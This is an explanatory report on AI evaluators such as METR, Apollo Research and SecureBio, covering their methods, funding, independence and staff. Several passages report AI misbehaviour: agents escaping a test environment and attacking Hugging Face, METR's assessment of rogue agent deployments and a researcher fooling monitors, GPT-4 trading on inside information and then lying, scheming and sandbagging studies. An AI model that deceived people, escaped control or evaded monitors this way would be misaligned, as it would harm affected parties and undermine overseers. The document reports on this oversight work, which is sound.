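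Barnes told Business Insider that METR was struggling to hire enough researchers despite its funding. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes a 2026 warning from Barnes that METR was under-resourced and could not build tests fast enough. The two statements are consistent if METR lacked staff rather than money.

### How the time-horizon study works

METR's best-known research measures AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. Length here means the time skilled people need for a task, not the time the agent spends on it. This puts small repairs and long research projects on one scale, and the result is easier to interpret than a score on exam questions.

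METR pays contractors with relevant skills to do each task and records how long they take. It then has AI agents attempt the same tasks repeatedly. Agents usually succeed more often on the shorter tasks, and METR fits a curve to the results. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is logistic, with task length on a logarithmic scale. It can be written as

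p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time people need, h is the 50% time horizon and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and the chance of success is one half, whatever the value of k.

In February 2026 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of 14.5 hours and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 3 minutes. Those figures imply a slope, k, of about 0.53, so the model should succeed on about 58% of tasks that take people eight hours and about 32% of tasks that take them 58 hours. Its success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, but it already fails about a fifth of tasks that take an hour. An employer who needed reliable work would therefore care more about the 80% horizon.

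METR found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months over six years. The best models had reached about an hour in early 2025 and an estimated 14.5 hours roughly a year later. That is almost four doublings, which suggests that progress had sped up considerably, although the later estimate is much less certain.

The study needs the usual engineering for testing agents, such as sandboxes and scaffolds, but on a large scale. METR runs its evaluations on Hawk, a platform it built around the UK institute's Inspect and released publicly in 2026. METR's monitoring researchers have partly automated the search for cheating. In December 2023, METR was already offering outsiders bounties for task ideas, detailed specifications and working tasks, because its small team could not produce enough.

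Human testers become the larger expense as tasks get longer. Suppose METR wanted three people to attempt each task and paid them $100 an hour. Timing them on a half-hour task would cost $150, but a 40-hour task would cost $12,000. Thirty of the longer tasks would take 3,600 hours and cost $360,000, even if everyone finished. METR could afford that, but finding the specialists and waiting for them to finish would be harder.

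### Why new models exhaust the tasks

Most of the tasks in the original study took contractors eight hours or less. They were long enough when the best agents could manage tasks of about an hour, because METR could see where the agents began to fail. Once an agent can do most of the longest tasks, it fails too rarely for METR to locate the task length at which it succeeds half the time, so METR has to extrapolate beyond its data.

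Claude Opus 4.6 illustrates this uncertainty. With its 80% horizon fixed at 1 hour 3 minutes, its 50% horizon would be about 26 hours if k were 0.43 instead of 0.53, and about 9.5 hours if k were 0.63. These curves differ only slightly on short tasks, so the few longest tasks largely determine the estimate. A single task that was broken or solved by cheating could shift it noticeably.

METR released an expanded set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026. Within weeks this too was "nearly saturated", according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February. The report also mentions that METR had corrected an error in its modelling. New tasks can take months to build and test, so a set designed to be much too hard for current models may be too easy by the time it is finished.

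Better models also made a different kind of METR study less reliable. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced software developers did 246 tasks with or without AI, and found that AI slowed them down. By the end of that year it was repeating the trial with about 40 developers (METR, *Progress Report*, 2025). Some developers refused to take part, or left out the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, because they did not want to risk having to work without it. Others ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. METR concluded that AI now probably sped developers up, but that this method could no longer measure by how much.

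METR has responded with longer and less uniform tests. In MirrorCode, which METR developed with the research group Epoch AI, agents must recreate complex programs without seeing the original code, and they have completed tasks that would take people weeks. METR has also set agents open-ended challenges, such as hacking its own infrastructure. These tests leave more room for models to improve, but models are harder to compare when there are only a few tasks and experts have to judge success.

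Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) found that evaluators in general were under pressure from the speed of AI development and rising computing costs. METR's experience is another reason to keep a standing team, since people who join in an emergency may find that the existing tests are already too easy for the newest models.

### From testing models to judging companies

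Testing a model before its release misses some of what worries METR most. Companies use their best models internally to write code and do research, sometimes for months before release. METR increasingly studies what these agents can do, whether they would do something harmful, and whether the company would catch them, because the risk from this internal use depends on all three.

Much of this work consists of reviewing risk reports in which companies argue that a certain risk is low. METR's staff read the full version and some supporting evidence, then publish their opinion of whether the argument holds. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the first such review, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible.

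METR became more critical in 2026. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, again with access to an unredacted version. In May, METR (2026) found that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI automating research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public versions of both reports. This is evidence that an outside team can change what a company writes, but it doesn't show whether the team can change when the company releases a model.

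For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to information about how they used them. METR assessed the risk of a "rogue deployment", a group of AI agents running without the company's knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going if the company made a serious effort to stop it. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

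A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat the software that monitors its agents, and disabled or fooled existing monitors with modest effort. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June explains that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes. Models at the time did most of their hard thinking in text that monitors could read, so METR judged that the same attack would be very difficult for a model.

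In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR published its review of the report's section on that risk on 20 October. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Based partly on examples withheld from the public version, METR also thought that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

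The agreement on "low" is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, because it depends on models having limited ability, and better models will not have that limit. In its next review, on 5 November, METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's view that most of the acceleration was probably due to AI doing AI research. If that is right, the October assessment could quickly become outdated.

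Judging companies requires somewhat different staff. In August 2026 METR was advertising for investigators who could work inside AI companies after an incident (*Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics*). The job paid more than any earlier METR job in the table. The work is closer to investigating a computer crime than to writing a benchmark, because the investigator has to reconstruct what happened from logs that an agent may have altered.

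### Independent money, borrowed access

METR does not accept money from AI companies, so none of them can punish it for a bad review by cutting its funding. It also refuses donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. Its income comes from foundations, wealthy individuals and the UK institute, plus a small amount from a contract to advise the European AI Office. Its first large institutional grant came in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a funding scheme based at the conference organisation TED.

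Companies give METR free use of their models on a large scale. In March 2026, attackers stole one of its access keys and used $600,000 of free credits in three weeks. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* reported that METR failed to notice partly because its own use was normally high. At the thieves' rate, a year of model use would cost about $10 million. METR's own use may be higher or lower, but a bill of that size would be comparable to what it spends on salaries. METR (2026) found no sign that the thieves had obtained sensitive information, and it hired a security lead after the theft and a second attack.

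With $71 million in new commitments, METR could probably pay to use public models for some time if companies stopped providing free credits. It could not buy access to unreleased models, internal records or staff interviews, which require a company's consent. Relying on companies for this access therefore limits METR's independence more than the free credits do.

In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ottenheimer (2026) pointed out in *METR DFIR Role* that the investigators worked on OpenAI's premises with data that OpenAI had assembled. For their first two visits they had only 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected, and they received the full set on the third. They used about $400,000 of donated credits to analyse the evidence with an OpenAI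 model that had taken part in the incident. OpenAI could redact the report and commented on its tone and emphasis.

Ottenheimer is a hostile critic who compares METR to an industry lobbyist, but his main facts come from METR's own disclosures. These facts show that, at least until the third visit, readers had to trust that OpenAI had left out nothing important, but they do not show that OpenAI changed the findings. METR also admitted that its method could not rule out deception by the model.

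Towards the end of 2026, Anthropic offered a stronger arrangement, giving six METR researchers work laptops, office space and roughly the access its own risk assessment teams have, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's publications. It can still ask METR to remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of how its models are built, but METR may say what kind of material was removed and whether it agrees.

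This is a large improvement on 2024, when METR needed companies' permission to publish. It also takes six people, about a quarter of METR's listed technical staff. Giving OpenAI, Google and Meta the same attention would take another 18, leaving almost nobody to build the next set of tests.

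## Apollo Research and the specialist contractors

METR was one of several outside organisations that gave Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce skills it did not yet have. Under its old name, ARC Evals, it was among the first partners the Taskforce announced, in September 2023. The Taskforce had 11 partners by the end of October. In February 2024, when the institute had 23 technical researchers of its own, Hogarth put the number of partners at over 20.

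The three progress reports named 14 of the partners.

| What they mainly supplied | Partners |
|---|---|
| Testing of AI models | ARC Evals, Apollo Research, Redwood Research, Advai |
| Cybersecurity | Trail of Bits, Pattern Labs |
| Biology | Gryphon Scientific, FutureHouse |
| Policy research | RAND |
| General engineering | Faculty, Fuzzy Labs |
| Tests of AI's social effects | Collective Intelligence Project |
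| Infrastructure for sharing data and models | OpenMined |
| Links with other researchers | Center for AI Safety |

The categories are approximate. RAND is best known for policy research, for example, but the Taskforce wanted RAND's staff to help assess the risks of advanced models alongside ARC Evals. The government also called every organisation a partner without saying which ones it paid. Apollo had a contract, while the Collective Intelligence Project lent its two founders.

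Partnerships gave the Taskforce access to people it would have struggled to recruit. Heidy Khlaaf led Trail of Bits' work on how AI affects cybersecurity. She specialised in checking safety-critical software, and at OpenAI she had led the safety evaluation of Codex, a coding model. The Taskforce arranged to work with her within three months of Hogarth's appointment.

The Taskforce wanted "a neutral third party" to develop the tests, so that AI companies would not be assessing their own models. But some of its partners, like its recruits, had ties to the industry. Khlaaf had worked at OpenAI, and ARC Evals had tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic.

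### Apollo Research's first year

Apollo Research announced its launch on 29 May 2023, about three weeks before Hogarth's appointment. The London-based organisation set out to detect scheming, in which an AI model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. It planned to combine behavioural tests with interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, because it expected that capable models would eventually fool any purely behavioural test.

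The founding team of eight had mostly worked in alignment research, and many already knew each other. Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive, had a more general background. His CV lists degrees in computer science and machine learning, and a doctorate on making Bayesian machine learning fast and scalable, which he was still writing up when he co-founded Apollo. He had also worked part-time for the research group Epoch AI.

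Apollo thought it was short of engineers and hands-on researchers, not ideas, and that it needed another $1.4 million for its first year. In June, Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, recommended $1,535,480 (*Apollo Research — Startup Funding*, 2023).

Apollo Research (2024) reported on its first anniversary that its team had grown from seven full-time posts to 15 in about eight months. It hired five more people by December 2024, which would have brought the team to 20 if nobody had left. It opened a San Francisco office in 2026, according to its *About Apollo*.

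Apollo found that new employees were usually ready to contribute to its main projects within a week or two. This is encouraging for efforts to mobilize researchers quickly, though Apollo chose its recruits carefully and they joined a team with a settled agenda. Money was more of an obstacle than training, and some candidates took jobs in industry because Apollo could not meet their salary expectations, or could not make a firm offer quickly enough while its own funding was uncertain.

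### The insider-trading demonstration

Five months after its launch, Apollo produced one of the demonstrations at the Bletchley Park summit, though members of the Taskforce presented it. According to the BBC's *AI bot capable of insider trading and lying, say researchers*, GPT-4 played a trader at an invented investment firm in a simulation. In messages, supposed colleagues told the model that the firm needed good results, gave it a tip about a coming merger, and explained that trading on such information was illegal.

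The model acknowledged that it should not use the tip. After another message about the firm's difficulties, it bought the shares anyway. It then denied having used inside information when a supposed colleague asked.

The researchers saw the same behaviour consistently when they repeated the test, but they had to search for a scenario that produced it. Hobbhahn found the need to search "a little bit soothing". He said models would not act this way in most situations, and that the deception was more an accident than a plot. He thought OpenAI was not surprised by the result.

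The demonstration is good evidence that a public model could deceive its users without being told to. It is much weaker evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use, because Apollo picked the scenario for its outcome. A company deciding whether to release a model would need results from many situations that were not chosen this way.

The UK institute later contracted Apollo to help build tests of deception. Apollo had written its own software for running evaluations, but in November 2024 it announced that it was switching to the institute's Inspect, which had become good enough for Apollo to prefer it.

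### From non-profit to company

Apollo also worked for AI companies. In its first year it looked for weaknesses in an OpenAI service that lets customers train models further, and advised another developer on its safety policy. In late 2024 it tested OpenAI's o1 before release. Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) reported that several leading models were capable of scheming in Apollo's test scenarios, and concluded that developers could no longer cite an inability to scheme as a general argument that their models were safe.

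Much of this work appeared in system cards, the safety documents that companies publish with new models. Foresight Institute's *Marius Hobbhahn* lists seven OpenAI and Anthropic models whose system cards include Apollo's results, and Apollo Research's *Scheming research* adds an eighth, GPT-5.6 Sol, from July 2026.

Despite these results, Apollo had only enough money for about nine months in December 2024. Its leaders were spending so much time on fundraising that their technical work and management suffered, and Apollo still described its salaries as uncompetitive.

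In January 2026, Apollo Research became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It explained that demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly and that a non-profit would struggle to keep up (Apollo Research, 2026). The company raised money from investors led by the venture capital firm 50Y and bought the non-profit's intellectual property at a price based on an outside valuation.

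Apollo had warily considered this possibility from the start. Its founders wrote in 2023 that they would prefer to rely entirely on philanthropic or public money, because maximising profit from auditing would create "obvious perverse incentives".

The new company's main safeguard is a "mission director", who holds one of the three board seats and has a special mandate to put the mission first. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo. Apollo describes mission directors as independent of the company and its funders, but Kokotajlo had been one of its official advisers since April 2024. He knows the organisation well and may be willing to challenge it, but he is not a complete outsider. The other two directors could also outvote him, unless his mandate includes a veto that Apollo has not described.

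The company also started selling Watcher, a tool that monitors AI coding agents and blocks dangerous actions. Apollo gave priority to customers at the frontier of developing or using agents, which means its customers could include the companies whose models it tests.

### Why SecureBio needs biologists

Apollo could do much of its work with machine learning researchers, because most people can tell that the simulated trader lied. SecureBio, a Boston non-profit that works to prevent biological disasters, relies on biologists at every stage of its evaluations, because far fewer people can tell whether a model has given good advice about a failed virology experiment.

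SecureBio recruited specialists with at least a year of graduate-level laboratory research to write one set of practical laboratory questions. The questions had to be hard for a biologist from another field to answer, even after a serious literature search. Other experts reviewed them, and SecureBio forbade the writers to use AI tools while drafting.

SecureBio paid contributors for each question and offered them $200 for each new specialist they recommended, if the recruit supplied at least five questions good enough to keep. It apparently expected to find suitable people through personal networks, much as Hogarth had found AI researchers.

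Experts also take the tests, to provide a human baseline. SecureBio often gives them only some of the questions, since nobody is expert in everything. In April 2026 SecureBio reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio's best-known benchmark, which was higher than any expert who had taken it. On another benchmark one expert beat the model, but had answered only two questions.

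SecureBio gave a margin of 0.3 percentage points for the virology score, based on at least ten runs, which is too small to account for the choice of questions. If the test's 322 questions are a sample of all the practical virology questions it could have asked, the standard error could be as much as √(0.52 × 0.48 / 322), or about 2.8 points. A biologist could easily miss this problem, and a machine learning engineer could miss a bad question.

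SecureBio's biologists also question models by hand. Three of them, with doctorates and a combined 36 years of laboratory experience, spent about 22 hours questioning GPT-5.5 during the eight days OpenAI gave SecureBio access. SecureBio found that the model sometimes announced a refusal and then supplied part of the answer anyway. An automated count of refusals would have recorded those replies as safe, and noticing the problem takes someone who can recognize a useful answer.

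SecureBio still needs engineers because it also tests whether agents can carry out long computational tasks in biology, which requires the usual scaffolds, tools and isolated environments. According to *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026), its AI team tripled in size in 2025 and combined virologists with machine learning researchers, software engineers and policy staff.

Even evaluators with this mixture of skills have not answered the most important question, which is how much real-world danger a model poses. By mid-2026 GPT-5.6 Sol was outscoring every expert on all of SecureBio's knowledge tests, but Mueller and Donoughe thought it was still unclear how such scores translate into that danger. NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, said that no current type of biological evaluation measures the risk directly. It had brought together evaluators from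 China, the European Union, Britain and the United States because differences in their methods could make findings about the same model look inconsistent.

### Who pays SecureBio

Open Philanthropy recommended $4 million over three years for SecureBio's general work. SecureBio has also received grants from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the leading AI companies set up, and several of those companies pay to license SecureBio's tests. It asks developers to cover its costs for some pre-release assessments and accepts no payment for others.

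Governments also pay SecureBio. The US institute gave it a contract for biological evaluations, and in February 2026 SecureBio (2026) announced another from the European Commission's AI Office. Under the European contract, SecureBio will supply existing tests, build new ones, and compare models' performance with experts'. It belongs to a consortium led by FAR.AI, another AI safety non-profit, which will monitor chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

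Using specialist contractors is probably cheaper for governments than hiring virologists who can also test language models, and it is certainly quicker. Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers, made a similar argument when the US institute chose it as an outside evaluator. It said that without third-party testing, governments would have to build their own costly testing infrastructure. Scale AI stood to gain from that conclusion, but Britain's experience suggests that building such infrastructure does take years.

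### Working for both sides

The drawback is that governments and AI companies often rely on the same evaluators. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 lists both SecureBio and the US institute as external evaluators of the model's biological abilities. But the US institute had also hired SecureBio to work on biological evaluations, so the two evaluators may have shared some methods and blind spots.

Companies have their own reasons for using outside evaluators. Frontier Model Forum (2025) said that third-party assessments can confirm safety claims, add independent methods and supplement a developer's expertise. But the testing is voluntary, so a company that dislikes an evaluator's conclusions can choose a different one next time. An evaluator that depends on the work might become less critical without anyone asking it to.

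Evaluators disagree about whether to take money from the companies they evaluate. METR refuses it altogether. Apollo thinks evaluators should charge a fair market price, as firms do in established industries. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo rejects any payment that depends on the results, and any separate grant or investment from a company it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company take no part in evaluating it.

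Apollo's approach has a precedent in financial auditing, where companies also pay their auditors. But the law generally requires large companies to have their accounts audited, whereas an AI company usually doesn't have to hire Apollo. Apollo's published rules do not mention sales of Watcher, which it began promoting after writing them. A large order from a company whose models Apollo tests could create the same pressure as a grant.

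SecureBio follows a shared standard, AEF-1, which it developed with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum. Under its version of the standard, SecureBio chooses its own methods, discloses who paid, and says publicly if it had too little access to reach a sound judgement. Developers see its reports before publication and can identify confidential information, but they cannot remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio also keeps some test questions entirely private so it can detect whether a model has been trained on the others.

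A shared standard makes it harder for a company to find a more compliant evaluator, at least among evaluators that adopt it. However, the evaluators wrote the standard themselves, and the main penalty for breaking it is presumably damage to their reputation.

Their published work provides some reassurance. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* states that the released model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%. That result is awkward for OpenAI, and an evaluator anxious to please would have had good reason to leave it out. It is harder to know how many criticisms evaluators soften before publication.

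Rules about payment do little to keep evaluators impartial when they help build what they later test. SecureBio has given AI companies datasets and lists of dangerous topics to keep out of their models' training, and it assesses how well models avoid such topics. Apollo worked with OpenAI on a method for reducing scheming, described in OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), while continuing to test the company's models for scheming. This work probably made the models safer, but it also gave both evaluators a stake in finding that their advice had worked.

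The question of independence arose again in August 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, gave $17.2 million to SecureBio's Detection team, which looks for new outbreaks by analysing wastewater and nasal swabs. SecureBio said that the grant put no limits on what its staff could publish, and that the team evaluating AI models had separate leaders and a separate budget. These are sensible protections against direct interference. But the grant was more than four times as large as Open Philanthropy's $4 million, and both teams belong to the same organisation, which might hope for another grant from the foundation.

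One proposal, published by Tech Policy Press, would have AI companies pay into a common fund for independent assessments, with the Frontier Model Forum providing some of the first money. Evaluators would then have less to fear from annoying a single company, but they would still depend on the industry as a whole unless outsiders decided how to spend the fund.

A contractor that a government relies on can also change direction. Apollo Research announced in *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) that evaluations had become its second priority, behind research on how scheming might arise in future models. It argued that tests of today's models cannot show what the next generation will do. The change may well be a better use of its researchers, but it is inconvenient for a government that was counting on them to keep building tests. The European Commission has a little more security in biology, since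 SecureBio has committed to three years of work.

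## Who the recruits were, and whether testers moved into alignment research

Apollo could turn from testing towards research on how scheming arises partly because most of its founders had come from alignment research. The other teams drew on the same community, though less heavily. Most of their leaders had already worked on AI safety, and many of the staff whose careers are public had at least trained in it. Some recruits came from ordinary software and machine learning jobs, and most of them joined as engineers.

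### Eighteen leaders and staff

The table covers 18 people who led or did technical work at the UK and US institutes, METR and Apollo. "None stated" means only that the person's short public biography mentions no earlier work on AI safety.

| Person | Team | Came from | Earlier safety work | Latest known post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | UK | Google DeepMind | Led alignment teams at OpenAI and DeepMind | Starting an alignment non-profit |
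| Jade Leung | UK | OpenAI | AI governance | Vice-chair, UK institute (chief technology officer until the end of September 2026) |
| David Krueger | UK | Cambridge University | Alignment research | Academic work and advocacy |
| Yarin Gal | UK | Oxford University | None stated | Former research director |
| Chris Summerfield | UK | Oxford University | None stated | Research director |
| Joseph Bloom | UK | Not stated | MATS fellowship | Head of model transparency |
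| Jacob Pfau | UK | New York University | Research on overseeing AI | Research scientist |
| Jacob Merizian | UK | Research on computing and language models | Interpretability | Research scientist |
| Alexandra Souly | UK | Microsoft, then university | Internship at a safety centre | Red team researcher |
| Alex Remedios | UK | His own consultancy | None stated | Institute engineer and Anthropic fellow |
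| Tomek Korbak | UK | Anthropic | Training models to be honest | OpenAI, until October 2026 |
| Paul Christiano | US | Alignment Research Center | Led an alignment team at OpenAI | Head of AI safety |
| Beth Barnes | METR | OpenAI | Alignment research | Chief executive |
| Ryan Greenblatt | METR | Redwood Research | Research on controlling AI | Technical staff |
| Rif A. Saurous | METR | Google | None stated | Technical staff |
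| Marius Hobbhahn | Apollo | University and Epoch AI | MATS fellowship | Chief executive |
| Mikita Balesni | Apollo | MATS | MATS fellowship | OpenAI, until October 2026 |
| Bronson Schoen | Apollo | Apple and Nvidia | None stated | Technical staff |

Thirteen of the 18 had done some safety work before they joined. The standard error on that share would be about 11 percentage points even if the sample were random, and it is far from random. It consists of people whose careers are easy to trace, so it overrepresents leaders. Several of the staff profiles, including *Alexandra Souly (Alex)*, *Jacob Merizian*, *Jacob Pfau* and *Tomek Korbak*, come from the website of MATS, a fellowship that trains AI safety researchers and features people close to that community. The sample would miss a cloud engineer who joined the UK institute from a bank and never published anything.

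The sample is also small compared with the teams. In *Situational Awareness in Government*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Irving said that the UK institute had about 250 people, close to 100 of them technical. The table has only one person from the US institute. The true share of recruits with no safety background is therefore probably higher than five in 18, especially among engineers.

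The pattern is clearer among the leaders, because there are few of them and their careers are well known. Irving, Leung, Christiano and Barnes had all worked at OpenAI. Irving called Christiano his favourite collaborator there, and Barnes later joined Christiano's research centre. According to GovAI's *Jade Leung*, Leung helped to found the group, which researches AI policy. She also co-wrote *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, the 2023 paper that set out the idea of dangerous-capability evaluations. All four had helped to define the problem that their teams then worked on, so they did not need to be persuaded that it mattered.

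These recruits were deciding where to work on safety. When Irving was considering leaving DeepMind, he asked many people for advice, and all but one thought the institute was the better choice. He believed that safety research at a company also speeds up AI progress. He thought the benefits could outweigh that risk, but the trade-off made him uneasy day to day.

Gal, Summerfield and Saurous were already known for work in other fields. Gal ran a machine learning group, Summerfield was a cognitive neuroscientist, and Saurous had worked at Google on subjects such as speech synthesis. Summerfield's work at the institute concerns how AI influences people, which a neuroscientist is well qualified to study. This suggests that one way to attract established scientists is to give them a part of the problem that falls within their own field.

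Irving's own career makes the division between insiders and converts look less sharp. He trained in computational physics and geometry, and left university with a bias against statistics. Around 2013 he decided that machine learning would keep improving. He and a colleague started a company to autocorrect code, but it failed, partly because neither knew much machine learning. In 2015 he joined Google Brain to learn it. He knew about AI safety by then but saw no good way to work on it. He took it up at OpenAI, where Christiano and Dario Amodei, later Anthropic's chief executive, had already thought about it at length.

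Irving had therefore also moved into alignment research from other work, but the move took several years, and AI companies paid for most of it. The British government hired him already trained. A government that needed a hundred alignment researchers within a year could not train them the same way.

Some of the less senior staff made a smaller career change. Remedios had worked at a games studio and on Amazon's video service, then ran a consultancy that built cloud systems for machine learning teams. He now works on Inspect, the UK institute's evaluation software, which requires much the same skills. Schoen worked on self-driving systems before joining Apollo. Souly is harder to classify because she had been a software engineer at Microsoft but had also studied machine learning and interned at the Center for Human-Compatible AI before joining the UK institute's red team.

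### Training routes

MATS is the largest organised route into the field. Its fellows spend 12 weeks on research with an experienced mentor, and its mentors have included staff from the UK institute, METR and Apollo. MATS counted 446 fellows over four years and said that about 80% of its alumni worked in AI safety or security. If that share holds for all 446, that is roughly 350 people, more than twice the combined technical staff of the UK institute, the US institute and METR. About 10% of alumni had co-founded organisations, including Apollo.

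It is unclear how many MATS alumni joined the institutes and evaluators. MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025 and received 123 replies. It asked whether they worked for a government but did not publish the figure. The categories it did publish overlap confusingly. Of the 18 respondents from the latest cohort, 94% supposedly worked at a safety organisation and 100% at a frontier AI company. Respondents were also more likely than the average alumnus to have done well.

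Asked in the same survey how the MATS fellowship had helped them, 32 respondents mentioned research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The fellowship evidently teaches people something, but it also helps employers recognise people who were already capable. That help matters in a small field where, as the UK institute's former adviser Peter Wallich complained, standard government hiring makes specialists hard to spot.

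Christopher Clay looked at 647 alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS, in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, and also found that about 80% still worked in AI safety. He warned that the figure was only indicative. He had no formal definition of safety work, used AI tools to extract some of the data, and could include only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn. He estimated that about 4.5%, or around 30 people, worked at frontier AI companies outside the safety teams. An earlier survey, *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, found two alumni at Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model acquires most of its abilities, though one of them also worked on alignment.

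Only 12.4% of the people in Clay's data had previously done another safety fellowship. He took this as a sign that the programmes mostly recruit from outside the usual path. That is possible, but people often leave less competitive programmes off their profiles, and someone can follow AI safety for years without joining a fellowship.

ARENA, a four-to-five-week course in London that teaches machine learning engineering for AI safety, has published more about its participants' backgrounds. About 370 people applied for its January 2026 course and 29 took part. According to ARENA, they included seven software engineers and seven people who were doing or had recently finished a doctorate, but only three who already worked as AI safety researchers. ARENA also reported that ten of the 33 participants in a 2024 course had spent more than four years as software engineers at top companies.

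These look like the mainstream engineers that an emergency programme would want, but most of them had decided on AI safety before they arrived. ARENA advertises mainly to people interested in AI safety, and selects applicants partly on how likely they are to pursue safety over general AI development. Participants in the 2026 course rated their confidence that technical AI safety was the right career for them at 8.3 out of 10 at the start and 8.7 at the end. The course gave them skills and contacts, but they seem to have needed little persuading.

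The course taught evaluation quickly. In one week, participants covered threat models, scaffolds and the UK institute's Inspect software, and their average confidence with evaluations rose from 4.5 to 7.9 out of 10. Participants who had just enjoyed the course may have overrated what they learned, but the result fits Apollo's experience that new employees could contribute to its main projects within a week or two.

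ARENA has also said, without giving numbers, that former participants became engineers at Apollo, METR and the UK institute. When the 2026 course ended, four participants were being considered for jobs in technical AI safety, and 24 others were applying or planning to.

Far more people want training than there are places. MATS received about 2,200 applications for its summer 2026 programme and made about 120 offers. Yet METR, which had plenty of money that year, could not find enough suitable researchers. The most likely explanation is that few of the people interested have enough experience. By then, METR wanted people who could lead a project from start to finish. Someone who has completed a five-week course can help build an evaluation but is rarely ready to lead one.

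### The UK institute's alignment work

The UK institute is the best place to look for a move from testing into alignment research, because it started with evaluations and added alignment later. Its alignment team concentrates on honesty. It aims to get models to avoid deception and to report what they know with the right degree of confidence. Irving thought honesty was only part of alignment, but the most important part for the institute and a suitable one for a government body.

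Much of the neighbouring work is still a kind of testing. One team uses adversarial methods to see when models misbehave, and another uses statistics to study which factors make them do what Irving called "sketchy things". Joseph Bloom's team studies whether researchers can tell when a model deliberately underperforms on a test, according to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*. Studying what models are inclined to do is closer to alignment than measuring their abilities, but it doesn't by itself correct bad inclinations.

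When the institute began its research on AI control, which looks for ways to limit the harm a misaligned model could do, no developer had such defences in place. Some researchers therefore built simulated defences, and others attacked them. Irving wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that both OpenAI and Anthropic had deployed monitoring systems of this general type by 2026, but he did not say that the institute's work was the reason.

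For most other alignment research, the institute pays outside researchers. In July 2025 it launched a fund called the Alignment Project with more than £15 million from governments, charities and companies. By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, and the institute had announced the first 60 projects in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also partners, so the fund depends partly on companies whose models the institute tests.

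More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert review. About one application in 13 succeeded. The Alignment Project has since said that it awarded more than £27 million in this round, with grants of up to £1 million. The average grant was therefore about £450,000, enough to pay two or three researchers for about two years.

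In *The Alignment Project*, the fund's call for applications, the institute welcomed people just beginning to explore alignment and said that progress would need researchers "who may have never considered this topic before". It has named the successful applicants but has not said how many were new to the field.

The institute described three different kinds of project in detail. LawZero, an AI safety non-profit, is building a system that checks its own hypotheses and explains its reasoning in ordinary language. Its founder, the machine learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, is on the institute's advisory board. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, economists who study the theory of how rules and incentives shape behaviour, will apply it to AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict.

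Two of the three projects have leaders who built their careers outside AI safety. The institute picked these examples to show the range of its grants, so the proportion among all 60 could be much lower. The newcomers received their grants only in 2026, so it is too early to say whether their ideas will help.

Grants avoid several of the institute's hiring problems. Bergemann did not have to leave Yale, pass British security vetting or accept a civil service salary. A professor with a grant may also bring in students who would never have applied to a government institute. But the institute cannot redirect 60 outside teams to an urgent problem as easily as it could redirect its own staff.

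### Research outside the companies

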